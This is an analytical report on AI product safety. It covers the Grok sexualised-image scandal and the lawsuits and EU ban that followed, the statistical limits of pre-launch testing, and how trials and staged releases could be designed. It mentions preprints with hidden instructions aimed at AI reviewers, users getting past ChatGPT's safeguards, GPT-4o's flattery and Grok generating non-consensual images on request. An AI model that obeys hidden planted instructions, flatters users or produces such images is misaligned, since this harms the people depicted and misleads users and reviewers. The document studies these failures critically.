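The number of images was harder to predict than the kind of misuse. No earlier undressing tool had been part of a social network this large, so its developers had no comparable launch to learn from. But they could have seen that the tool lacked adequate safeguards without forecasting millions of images. AI Forensics found that simple requests worked and users didn't have to circumvent anything. Staff could have discovered this in an afternoon by testing the tool on photographs of adult volunteers. Once the surge began, X could count the images as they appeared, but it still took more than a week to restrict them.

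### The users' responsibility and the company's

People who ask for a sexualised picture of a stranger usually know what they are doing, unlike a patient who forgets to mention a symptom. Musk said on 3 January that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. xAI's terms also make users responsible for what Grok produces. Similarly, people do not usually blame the maker of a photo editor when someone uses it to fake a nude picture.

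Punishing users is also practical in some cases. CIR found that a substantial share of the abuse came from prolific accounts, and it could at least roughly locate 16 of the 20 most active. Paying subscribers usually leave billing details, so they are easier to trace and to keep off the network after a ban. If prosecutors and X did nothing about the abusers, some would move to another tool.

But unlike a photo editor, xAI's software produced each fake on request, and Grok's own account posted it. The company could also prevent far more abuse than the courts could. Irish police had 244 investigations under way by March, each needing officers' time. On X, the share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to less than a tenth within two weeks.

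CIR notes that some X users instead blamed the women, asking why they had posted photographs of themselves. A driver can watch the road and a patient can describe more symptoms, but the only precaution for a woman with a professional portrait on X was to take it down, which is a lot to ask when somebody else created the risk.

A company can be responsible for harm even when the user is too. The Miami jury in the Tesla case divided the blame between the driver and the manufacturer. A court could similarly convict the person who requested an image and still find that xAI should have blocked it.

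### Investigations and lawsuits

Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok within two weeks of the surge, and the Philippines followed. All three had restored access by 1 February, after X or xAI had promised or introduced safeguards. California's attorney general opened an investigation on 14 January. Police searched X's offices in Paris in February, and Musk did not attend a hearing there in April. Canada's privacy commissioner found in June that Grok had broken the country's privacy law.

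Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. The government said a law against creating non-consensual intimate images with AI would come into force that week. Sharing such images was already a crime. CIR explains that this offence covers pictures that expose intimate parts of the body through underwear or transparent clothing, the most common kind in its sample. But the Online Safety Act appears to regulate Grok only as part of X, which would leave the same tool on Grok's website outside Ofcom's reach. Britain's data protection regulator is also investigating X and xAI.

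Individuals have sued too. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI in March over abuse images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them. The Labour MP Jess Asato sued in June over fake sexualised images of her. A survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that Grok used photographs of her to generate new illegal images (Robins-Early, 2026, *Child sexual abuse survivor alleges Elon Musk’s AI chatbot used photos*). Vergnolle mentions accusations that xAI trained its model on abuse material. If a court accepted them, xAI could hardly blame users for that part of the harm, because users don't choose the training data.

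The European Commission opened formal proceedings against X on 26 January. They concern whether X assessed and reduced Grok's risks, and whether it sent the Commission a risk report before adding Grok's functions to the network, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). The Commission considered X's January changes insufficient and can fine it up to 6 per cent of its turnover, as El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas generadas* (2026) reports. Vergnolle still described the case as undecided in early December.

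### The EU's ban

The EU also amended its AI Act to ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026, and the ban has applied since 2 December. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* gives the maximum fine as €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. National authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and people can complain to them or go to court.

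The ban covers apps built to undress people. It also covers systems that companies put on the market without reasonable safety measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). This second category is the most relevant to a general image tool like Grok. Telling users how to behave is no longer enough, and a provider must also make the misuse difficult. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, mentions safe prompt design and abuse detection as examples of such measures.

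Many of the January images may still fall outside the ban. *EU Bans AI 'Nudify' Apps and Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes From December 2* (Faisal, 2026) describes the ban as covering realistic depictions of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. An ordinary bikini picture shows neither, however humiliating it is for the woman in it. Images showing transparent clothing are harder to classify. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027. Canadian legislators, by contrast, amended a criminal-law bill in April to include "nearly nude" images.

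Vergnolle doubts whether Europe needed another law when it hadn't yet enforced the Digital Services Act against X. That criticism is fair for Grok's account on X, because the Act already required X to assess the account's risks. But the Act doesn't cover Grok's separate app and website, according to AI Forensics, and those remained open when X restricted the account. The new ban can apply to them too. On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep undressing apps from reaching users through their services.

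## Why behaviour is hard to bound in advance

Several of the failures in these six cases would have been cheap to find before launch. Finding one problem is easier than showing that no serious problem remains, though, and a safety claim has to do the second. It needs a *bound*, an upper limit on the probability or severity of harm that evidence supports. The argument that behaviour is especially hard to bound has four premises:

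1. A claim that a system is safe to launch is a bound on harm under stated conditions.
2. Some of those conditions concern what people will do.
3. People change what they do in response to the system.
4. No theory of social behaviour has a known domain of validity, as Newtonian mechanics does.

If all four are true, a developer can't calculate how people will behave after launch. The developer has to observe people before they have responded to the product, so a bound on their behaviour is possible but weak.

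Experiments suggest that people's behaviour depends on the system and even on how a company presents it. *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces* (Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia, 2024) reviews 27 articles on the subject. In one experiment, telling people that an AI system had good, evil or neutral motives changed how they interacted with it, although the model was the same. In another, ChatGPT users who wanted to keep their chat history but stop OpenAI from training on it had to find a request form in a help page, and none of the participants found it. A developer who tested the same model with a different interface could have wrongly predicted what people would do.

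### Theories of people and theories of motion

Worden lists three properties of a good theory in the natural sciences. Scientists know fairly precisely where the theory applies. A few assumptions explain a large amount of data there. With a few exceptions, such as chaotic systems, the theory also predicts what will happen and how uncertain the prediction is.

Newton's mechanics has all three. Its formula for momentum is too low by a fraction of about v²/2c², where v is an object's speed and c is the speed of light. For a car travelling at 30 metres per second, the error is about 5 parts in 10¹⁵. At a tenth of the speed of light, it is half a per cent. An engineer can therefore work out before building anything whether the theory is accurate enough.

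Social theories have no equivalent of v/c, the ratio of an object's speed to the speed of light, which physicists use to tell when Newtonian mechanics will be inaccurate. The crossing game gives an exact threshold for stepping in front of a car, but nobody can say in advance which pedestrians and streets it describes. Worden goes too far in claiming that social theories are not compared systematically with large amounts of data, since economists and epidemiologists do this routinely. But they usually don't know where a theory stops applying, and a pattern that held for ten years can fail in the eleventh.

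If a taxi were controlled by a few lines of ordinary code that stopped it whenever something was in front, an engineer could prove what it would do in every situation and still not know how often people would stand in its way. This argument therefore doesn't depend on Worden's more disputed claims that nobody can have a usable theory of a large neural network and that passing a test shows only that the system passed that test.

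### Forecasts that change the outcome

The economist Oskar Morgenstern raised a similar problem in 1928. He argued that an authoritative economic forecast changes what people do, and so changes the outcome it was meant to predict. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon showed in reply that a public forecast can still come true if the outcome responds to it without jumps (described in Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*).

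Suppose a traffic app forecasts the share of drivers who will take a bridge, and a busier forecast puts more drivers off. If the app announces a share x, the share who then take the bridge is 0.8 − 0.6x. When it announces 20 per cent, 68 per cent take the bridge. The forecast is right if it announces 50 per cent, because 50 per cent then take it.

So Morgenstern was wrong to think such forecasts impossible in principle. But the app's developer needs to know how drivers respond to find the 50 per cent, and the result doesn't cover people who all switch at once. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below one half and 0 otherwise. A forecaster in that example who kept predicting the last outcome would alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

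### Gaming a known rule

People can also change a system's inputs. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. The Jury publishes a classifier, a rule that accepts or rejects people according to their attributes. The Contestant sees the rule and may change those attributes, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. The Jury wants to judge people by their original attributes. The Contestant receives 1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus the cost of any changes, so someone who would otherwise be rejected will make the changes needed for acceptance if they cost less than 2.

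Their example is school admissions. The number of books in a child's home correlates with success at school, but parents who know that a school counts books can buy ones they never read. Suppose, with invented figures, that a school wants children from homes with more than 100 books, and that admission is worth exactly the cost of 60 extra books to each family. If the school requires 100 books, every family that starts with more than 40 will get in. If it requires 160, only those that start with more than 100 will, as the school intended, but a family with 120 books will have to buy 40 more.

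This works only if the school knows what the books cost. If families find them at half the price, they will buy almost 120, and every home that started with more than 40 will again meet a requirement of 160.

Hardt and colleagues assume that both players know the cost. For costs with a simple structure, like the price of books, they give an efficient way to compute a nearly optimal rule. For costs in general, they prove that even approximating the best rule well is computationally intractable, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) repeats that finding the best rule overall is intractable. A rough estimate of the cost may be enough in practice. On spam data from a Brazilian social network, Hardt and colleagues' method beat a standard classifier even when their estimate was quite inaccurate. But they simulated the spammers' responses, so the experiment doesn't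 show how real spammers would have reacted.

Later work relaxes these assumptions. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the designer doesn't know people's costs and learns by proposing one rule after another and watching the responses, so most of the learning happens after launch. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021), people don't know the rule and have to estimate it from examples. Secrecy can slow gaming, but Hardt and colleagues warn that rules leak and that outsiders can often infer them from the decisions.

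Some researchers have gamed AI systems that review scientific papers. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei Asia reported finding 17 preprints with hidden instructions asking AI reviewers for favourable reviews. Their authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries. Adding an instruction takes almost no effort, whether the paper is weak or strong, so raising the threshold wouldn't separate the two as it did with the books. One author defended the practice as a way to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. If that was the motive, the author was responding to the reviewers' behaviour as well as to the software, and a developer would have had to predict both.

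### Retraining on behaviour that the system has changed

Developers often cope with changing behaviour by retraining a system on recent data, but people produced those data partly in response to the previous version. Perdomo and colleagues call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge more interest, which makes default more likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) holds that every prediction about people is performative. That is too broad, because a prediction that nobody hears about or acts on changes nothing, but it is a reasonable assumption about a product with many users.

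Strategic classification starts from people's aims and costs. As *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (2025) explains, performative prediction instead assumes that their behaviour changes smoothly, whatever their reasons. Let θ stand for a system's settings and D(θ) for the cases that arise once people are using it. A loss function scores how badly the system does in each case. The *performative risk* is the average loss over the cases that the system itself brings about:

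PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

If the loss measures harm, this is the quantity that a launch claim has to bound. A test before launch measures the new system on behaviour that people developed under the old one. If φ is the old system, then, in a decomposition that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give,

PR(θ) = loss of θ on D(φ) + [loss of θ on D(θ) − loss of θ on D(φ)]

The test estimates the first term. The term in brackets is the extra loss caused by people's response to the launch, and the developer has no data on it yet.

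The theory can still bound that term. Perdomo and colleagues call behaviour *ε-sensitive* if changing the system by one unit moves the distribution of cases by at most ε units. If moving the distribution by one unit changes the average loss by at most L, and the two systems differ by d, the term in brackets is at most L × ε × d. With L = 0.01 and d = 1, a tested harm rate of 0.001 could rise to 0.002 if ε is 0.1, or to 0.021 if ε is 2. A developer who knows ε can therefore calculate a bound, but ε describes how people react and can't be found by inspecting the product.

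The same number determines whether retraining settles down. A system is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it generates would leave it unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining approaches a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

Here γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the settings move away from the best ones, and β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. Each retraining multiplies the distance from the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so the distance shrinks when that number is below 1. If people respond strongly enough to raise it to 1 or more, retraining can fail to settle.

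Consider a video site that predicts how long people will watch a clip and promotes the clip accordingly. Suppose that people watch for 10 minutes anyway, plus e minutes for every minute predicted. If the site scores its predictions by squared error, γ and β are equal, and the condition becomes e < 1. Each retraining sets the new prediction to the time people last watched:

next value = 10 + e × last value

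| Retraining | e = 0.5 | e = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| Long run | Approaches 20 | Grows without limit |

Both columns show 10 after the first retraining, so one round of data isn't enough to tell whether a site's predictions will settle or diverge.

If people's response stays the same, three successive values are enough to measure its strength. Hardt (2026) shows in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* that the strength, e, in a model like this one is the second change divided by the first. For 0, 10 and 15, that is 5/10, or 0.5. But suppose e rises to 1.2 just after the value reaches 15, perhaps because users have discovered a new feature. The next value is 28, so the method divides 13 by 5 and gives 2.6, which is neither the old strength nor the new one.

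Hardt also proves that retraining can settle even when people respond very strongly, if the developer adds a penalty for large predictions. With a penalty of 0.5, the rule becomes

next value = (10 + 1.2 × last value) / 1.5

and the value approaches 33.3 instead of growing forever. This is useful for keeping a system under control, but it doesn't make the system accurate. When the site predicts 33.3 minutes, people watch for 50.

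A stable system can still be unsafe. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable system generates never contradict its predictions. They also distinguish learning, where a system fits how people already behave, from steering, where it moves them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a video site could predict what people will watch very accurately by getting everybody to watch the same few videos.

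Evidence about real values of ε is scarce. Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining with real credit records for 18,357 people and let them manipulate three of ten attributes, such as the number of open credit lines. A formula supplied the people's responses, so the simulation shows how retraining behaves for a given ε but not what ε a bank would encounter.

### What 1,000 testers can rule out

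If 1,000 people try a system and none comes to harm, the risk is probably low, but it may not be zero. Let p be the chance that a user comes to harm. The chance that 1,000 independent testers all escape harm is

(1 − p)^1000

which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.003. The developer can therefore be 95 per cent confident that p is below 0.3 per cent. If the product later has 1.2 billion weekly users, 0.3 per cent of them is 3.6 million people.

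The true number might be far smaller, but this test can't rule out 3.6 million. To lower the limit to 1,000 people, the developer would need about 3.6 million testers, with none of them harmed.

Testing more people helps only if the testers resemble the later users. Suppose that 1 per cent of users are unlike anyone in the test, perhaps because they are much younger or in a crisis. The test gives no limit for those people, so in the worst case all of them come to harm. The overall limit rises to about 1.3 per cent, or 15.6 million people. With a million testers instead of 1,000, the limit would still be about 12 million, because almost all of it comes from people the test didn't cover.

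Even a perfectly representative sample can go out of date. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They infer that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That is correct, but with only about 63 per cent confidence; at 95 per cent confidence, the upper limit is three per million. They add that the inference might fail if human drivers got used to such cars and became more aggressive around them, even if the cars stayed the same.

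Users also search harder than testers for ways to defeat safeguards. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, but users got round its safeguards within a day of release. A company could test with millions of simulated users, but those in the Oxford medical trial behaved so differently from real patients that using more of them would not help.

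### Insurance, caution and design

Insurers' business, however, depends on predicting how people behave. An insurer can't predict which drivers will crash next year but can predict roughly how many will. If 100,000 drivers each have a 5 per cent chance of making a claim, independently of one another, the insurer should expect 5,000 claims. In 95 years out of 100, the number will be between about 4,865 and 5,135.

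This is a good reply to the claim that human behaviour is simply unpredictable, but the insurer has years of claims from similar drivers and can change its prices every year. The developer of a new kind of product has no such record. Users of AI systems also copy one another, so their behaviour isn't independent. Suppose a trick for misusing a product has an even chance of spreading online. If it spreads, 9 per cent of users misuse the product, and if it doesn't, 1 per cent do. The average is still 5 per cent, but among 100,000 users the number who misuse the product will be close to either 1,000 or 9,000, and having more users wouldn't bring the share any closer to 5 per cent.

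Epidemiologists can forecast how an infection will spread if people carry on as usual, but a frightening forecast may persuade people to stay at home, which makes the forecast look wrong. With data from earlier waves, they can include that reaction in the model. Similarly, hundreds of millions of driverless miles now give a fairly good idea of how often other road users' behaviour leads to a serious crash with a Waymo. The argument from the four premises is therefore strongest at a first launch and gets weaker with experience, as long as the product and its users don't change too quickly.

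A developer can also act sensibly without a precise prediction. Worden concedes that social theories can give broad ranges of probability, and that taking the whole range into account may lead to more caution about what an AI system may do. Suppose a company thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that its product will harm one user in 100,000, and a 10 per cent chance that it will harm one in 100. For a million users, the expected number harmed is

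0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,009

Nearly all of that comes from the unlikely case, so the company should prepare for it even though it probably won't happen.

That reasoning is sound, so a developer that is uncertain about how people will behave must still make an estimate. But the answer depends on the chance of the bad case, which nobody has measured. If the company put that chance at 1 per cent, the expected number would fall to about 110. Before launch there may be no evidence to choose between 1 and 10 per cent, and a company that wants to launch has an obvious reason to prefer 1.

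Removing an option avoids the need to predict how people would use it. If an image tool can't edit photographs of real people, its developer doesn't have to estimate how many users would ask it to undress a stranger. If no AI system reviews papers, authors gain nothing by hiding instructions in them. Where removal is possible, it is the most convincing answer to the argument that behaviour is hard to bound in advance, because the safety claim no longer depends on users behaving well.

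Removing an option to prevent misuse also takes it away from well-behaved users, including someone who only wanted to brighten a family photograph. The developer has to remove the option completely, because users will look for ways around a refusal. Some harm also comes from the product's main function, which can't be removed. For example, a developer can't prevent emotional dependence by removing conversation from a chatbot.

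### World models that include people

Some researchers hope to prove that AI systems are safe instead of relying mainly on tests. Dalrymple and colleagues call this approach *guaranteed safe AI* and divide it into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that, according to the world model, the system meets the specification, or puts a limit on the probability that it won't.

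This requires a world model that covers every future effect that matters to the specification. Worden argues that the model must therefore include people's social and mental lives, because AI systems have unforeseen consequences there as well as in the physical world. Dalrymple and colleagues agree that many world models will have to include people, but they doubt that anyone can build a highly accurate model of human behaviour that people can also understand.

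"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks approaches to modelling the world by how much safety each would give if it succeeded. Level 0 has no explicit world model. Level 3 uses models of cause and effect that human experts have fully checked, and level 4 uses models formally verified against the laws of physics. At level 5 the proof holds for every possible world, so it needs no model. The paper accepts that social phenomena can't be modelled with the highest rigour, and suggests combining strong models of a system's engineering with weaker models of people. That is practical, but if the safety specification depends on what people do, the guarantee is no stronger than the model of people.

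Their most useful proposal is to give the world model a set of possible behaviours, without probabilities, and require the verifier to show that the system is safe for every one of them. This avoids having to predict what a person will do, but the developer still has to choose the set.

Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 2.5 seconds to stop. A pedestrian moving at 0.22 metres per second, the limit drawn from the Aachen recordings, covers 0.55 metres in that time, while a child running at 3 metres per second covers 7.5 metres. If the safety proof covers only the recorded speeds, it is easy but doesn't protect the child. If it must also cover the possibility that anyone on the pavement might run at the child's speed, the car has to slow down for almost everybody it passes.

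Any realistic set of human behaviours includes blocking a driverless taxi for ten minutes, so no verifier could prove both that the taxi never drives at a person and that its passengers never get stuck.

The world model may also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the chance of a model error at each step is known to be at most q, a proof covering n steps holds in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − q)^n. If each step is a day and q is 0.1 per cent, this minimum probability is about 91 per cent over 90 days and 69 per cent over a year. For the part of the model that describes people, estimating q is as difficult as estimating ε.

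Dalrymple and colleagues answer the objection that the world is too complex to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is useful because an engineer can challenge an assumption about passengers or patients only if somebody has written it down. They also argue that if an AI system is capable enough to carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is less convincing for the kinds of harm in the six cases, which didn't require the system to plan anything. GPT-4o could flatter its users, and Grok could produce the pictures its users asked for, without an accurate model of what people would do next.

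## What can be tested and required before launch

Developers can find out a good deal before launch, even if they can't predict exactly how people will behave. The methods range from tests that take a few people a few days to studies that take months and thousands of participants.

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) divides tests into three layers. Capability tests examine the system by itself, for example by counting its factual errors. Human-interaction tests examine how the system affects the people who use it, such as whether they believe the errors. Systemic tests look for effects on institutions or society, such as a loss of trust in the news.

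Weidinger and colleagues surveyed the existing tests in October 2023 and found that most were capability tests. Developers also reported mainly capability tests when they announced large models. OpenAI has since said it would add emotional reliance to its standard tests, but a test that only scores replies to prepared prompts is still a capability test. It can show that a model encourages a lonely user to ring a friend, but not whether the user then rings one.

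### Listing what people have to do

The method that takes the least effort is to write down what people must do for the system to be safe, and what could happen if they don't. Nancy Leveson, an American safety engineer, developed a form of this analysis that treats people as part of the system. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies her ideas to AI.

Dobbe argues that a single part can be reliable by itself, but safety is a property of the whole system, including its users and the rules they follow. An accurate face-recognition program can be dangerous if a malicious person uses it. Weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, but aircraft still fly safely because crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes. A chatbot's error rate is therefore not enough to establish whether it is safe.

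Leveson's method, known as STPA, has four steps. Applied to Tesla's Autopilot, they might go like this:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the situations that lead to them, such as a car approaching a parked vehicle while nobody brakes.
2. Draw a diagram of who controls what. The driver and the software both control the brakes, the software warns the driver, and Tesla decides when to lock a driver out.
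3. Ask how each action could be dangerous: if nobody takes it, if somebody takes it at the wrong moment, or if it lasts too long or not long enough. A driver might brake too late, for example.
4. Ask why that would happen. The driver might be reaching for a phone, or might expect the car to stop by itself.

The last step turns "the driver watches the road" into a statement specific enough for a researcher to test, such as "a driver who has had 50 uneventful trips still looks up within two seconds". The diagram also includes Tesla, so the analyst has to ask what the company should do when a driver like George McGee gets a tenth strikeout.

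A list of things people might do can't show how often they will do them, and it leaves out whatever its writers didn't think of. Engineers will probably think of distracted drivers, but it might take support staff, police officers or angry neighbours to think of a man with a car full of traffic cones. News archives also help, since reports of people blocking Waymo's vans and using Grok to undress women appeared well before the worst incidents.

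Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can judge a system's safety without knowing where and how people will use it. This is a good argument against making a single safety claim for everything ChatGPT does. But a developer can make separate safety claims for homework, medical questions and companionship, and test each with the people who use the product that way.

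### Simulated users

Another fairly cheap method is to have one language model play the user while another plays the assistant. In *HAICOSYSTEM*, Zhou, Kim and colleagues (2024) did this with AI agents, which can act through tools such as a web browser or a medical-records system. They prepared 132 scenarios in areas such as healthcare and finance. In one, there is smoke in the kitchen of a smart home, and the user wants to convince the agent that nothing is on fire. The agent has to work out the user's goal from the conversation.

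OpenAI's GPT-4o played both malicious and well-meaning users, made up the tools' responses, and marked each conversation against a checklist of safe and dangerous outcomes. The agents created a safety risk in 62 per cent of more than 8,000 conversations. The models are now old, and the researchers chose scenarios likely to cause trouble, so this isn't an estimate of how often a current agent goes wrong in ordinary use.

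The comparisons within the experiment are more useful. Tests that let a malicious user keep talking exposed up to three times as many risks as tests with a single message. Well-meaning users sometimes prevented harm by giving the agent information it lacked. A developer who tested only single messages would miss both effects.

Zhou and colleagues checked 100 of the conversations and judged the simulated user believable in 92. But even if every conversation in a test is believable, some behaviours can be much more or less common than they are among real users. Suppose that 30 per cent of real patients leave out an important symptom but only 2 per cent of simulated ones do. The test would make this omission look 15 times rarer than it is, even if each simulated patient seemed real. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial had a similar flaw, as they varied far less than people did.

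Zhou and colleagues warn against concluding that simulated users can fully replace real ones. Weidinger and colleagues say that tests of human interaction always require human participants, which makes a test with simulated users a capability test. Such a test is still worth running because if the assistant gives a simulated user dangerous advice, the developer has found a real fault that could also affect a person who typed the same words. The developer learns much less from 8,000 conversations without dangerous advice, because real people may type something else.

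### Trials with people

Trials with people cost more but can measure what people do with a system. They can even test misuse, if participants work on a stand-in for the harmful task. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners learn laboratory skills that somebody could misuse. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and gave the other 76 access to the internet alone. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group each participant was in.

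Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, but its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result does not rule out that the models helped. If 6.6 per cent of beginners succeed without a model, the result is compatible with about 1.6 to 17 per cent succeeding with one.

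The trial was too small because the work proved harder than the researchers had expected. They had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. At the lower rates they found, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial would need about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as this one had, for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent.

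There was some evidence that the models helped. People who had them generally got further through the tasks, even if they didn't finish. In an analysis they added afterwards, the researchers pooled the tasks and estimated that a model made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes no effect.

The result also depends on how well people use the models. Everyone had four hours of training beforehand, but 40 per cent of those with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and participants weren't allowed to study the subject outside the sessions. A determined person could practise for longer and use a newer model. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. A company that cited the trial as evidence of safety would be assuming that beginners won't get better at using its product.

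A second study of beginners, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), used computer tasks and found a different result. Beginners with language models did better than those without on seven of eight sets of tasks, and the models often did better still when they worked alone. A developer who tested only the model would therefore overestimate what a beginner can do with it, and one who tested beginners only on computer tasks might overestimate what they can do in a laboratory.

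Trials have limits that a larger sample doesn't remove. Weidinger and colleagues point out that tightly controlled experiments are good at finding causes but may not resemble real use, and that participants are often white, educated and from rich countries. The people most at risk may also be the ones a trial can't ethically include, such as suicidal teenagers, who shouldn't be given an untested chatbot.

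### Limited release with a stopping rule

A company can also stage the release, starting with a small number of ordinary users. Weidinger and colleagues class staged release as a way to study systemic effects, for example by letting one hospital adopt a system and observing how care changes. Unlike a trial on stand-in tasks, a staged release exposes people to whatever harm the product does, so the company should decide in advance what result will end it.

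Suppose a company wants fewer than one user in 1,000 to suffer serious harm from its product each month, and releases it to 10,000 people. If the true rate were exactly at that limit, it should expect ten cases in the first month. It could adopt these rules:

| Serious harms in the month | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Expand | A product at the limit would do this well only 3 per cent of the time |
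| 5 to 15 | Stay at 10,000 users and collect more data | The count is compatible with a rate on either side of the limit |
| 16 | Stop at once | A product at the limit would reach 16 only 5 per cent of the time, but one twice as dangerous would do so 84 per cent of the time |

Without the rule for expanding, the company might treat 12 harms as permission to carry on, because 12 is too few to prove that the product is too dangerous, even though it is more than the company was willing to accept. Requiring four or fewer harms makes the company show that the product is safe enough before more people get it.

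The company should set these numbers before it has customers to lose. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was also a limited release, but it measured whether users liked the model, and OpenAI had set no limit on flattery. Someone outside the company should decide what counts as a serious harm, because a manager who has already seen fifteen cases has an obvious reason to attribute the next one to something else.

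Some of the 10,000 people would come to harm in any month, with or without the product. If the company invites people at random from a waiting list, it can compare how often they come to harm with how often those still waiting do. But it will miss problems that only appear when many people use the product together. A way of misusing an image tool might never spread among 10,000 scattered users, but would spread quickly on a network where everyone could see the results.

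### A test plan for a companion chatbot

The plan below is for an invented companion chatbot for adults. Each row starts with an assumption the developer makes about people. All the thresholds are illustrative.

| Assumption | Measure | Sample | Duration | Do not launch if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal users say so plainly | Dangerous replies to hints written by clinicians, some of them late in long conversations | 3,000 conversations | Two weeks | There is even one |
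| Only adults use it | Teenagers who manage to open an account | 200 people aged 13 to 17, with their parents' consent | One afternoon | Five or more succeed |
| Users keep seeing other people | People whose time with friends and family falls by half | 1,900 adults with the chatbot and 1,900 without, at random | Six months | The trial can't rule out an increase of two percentage points |
| Users can stop when they want to | People who try to go a week without the chatbot and can't, or who become severely distressed | The roughly 1,500 users still in the trial | The last week of the trial | There are nine or more |
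| Other people behave like those in the trial | Serious harms confirmed by an outside reviewer | 10,000 people from a waiting list | One month | There are five or more (stop at 16) |

The first two tests are cheap, so the company should run them first. If 3,000 independent conversations produced no dangerous replies, the company could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about one in 1,000 conversations, but only for hints like these. The teenagers only try to get past the sign-up page and never talk to the chatbot. If five or more succeed, the company must either improve its age check or show that the chatbot is safe for teenagers too.

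The six-month trial needs so many people because the effect might be small. If 5 per cent of people would lose touch with their friends anyway and the chatbot makes no difference, a trial with about 1,500 people in each group has an 80 per cent chance of ruling out an increase of two percentage points. Recruiting 1,900 per group allows for a fifth to drop out. The researchers should keep interviewing people who stop using the chatbot, because some may have stopped after it upset them. They should also ask the comparison group about other companies' chatbots, since heavy use of those could hide an effect.

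If eight or fewer of 1,500 people fail during the week without the chatbot, testers can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of similar users have this problem. Participants need to agree to that week beforehand and have somebody to call. Staff should restore access for anyone in serious distress and count that person as a failure.

A good product can fail such a plan by chance. If it has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of the five tests, and the results are independent, it has only a 59 per cent chance of passing them all. The company should be able to fix a fault and test again with new participants, but it must report the first result. Otherwise it could repeat a test until the product passed.

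A product that passes may still harm many people. If just under 1 per cent of users can't stop using it, that is almost 10,000 people in every million. Whether that is acceptable is a value judgement. Weidinger and colleagues say this of all such thresholds, and argue that the judgement should be made through a legitimate process, such as by an expert group or a public body. A six-month trial also can't show how an AI companion affects someone over five years.

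### Foreseeable misuse in the EU AI Act

Few laws require tests like these. The EU's AI Act comes closest, for the systems it classes as high-risk. Under *Article 9*, as published by the European Commission, providers of these systems must identify the risks of intended use, estimate and evaluate the risks that may arise "under conditions of reasonably foreseeable misuse", and review the data they collect after launch. Teichmann, in *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act*, reads the Act as requiring providers to anticipate such misuse and apply measures that reflect the state of the art.

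Article 9 is weaker on misuse, because the clause that requires providers to adopt measures against the risks they identified mentions only intended use. The Act's article on human oversight does cover foreseeable misuse, and *Recital 65*, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, assumes that providers will take measures against it. The recital also says that these measures shouldn't require additional training of the system, although it encourages providers to consider such training. The lack of a training requirement could matter for a fault like GPT-4o's flattery, which came from training.

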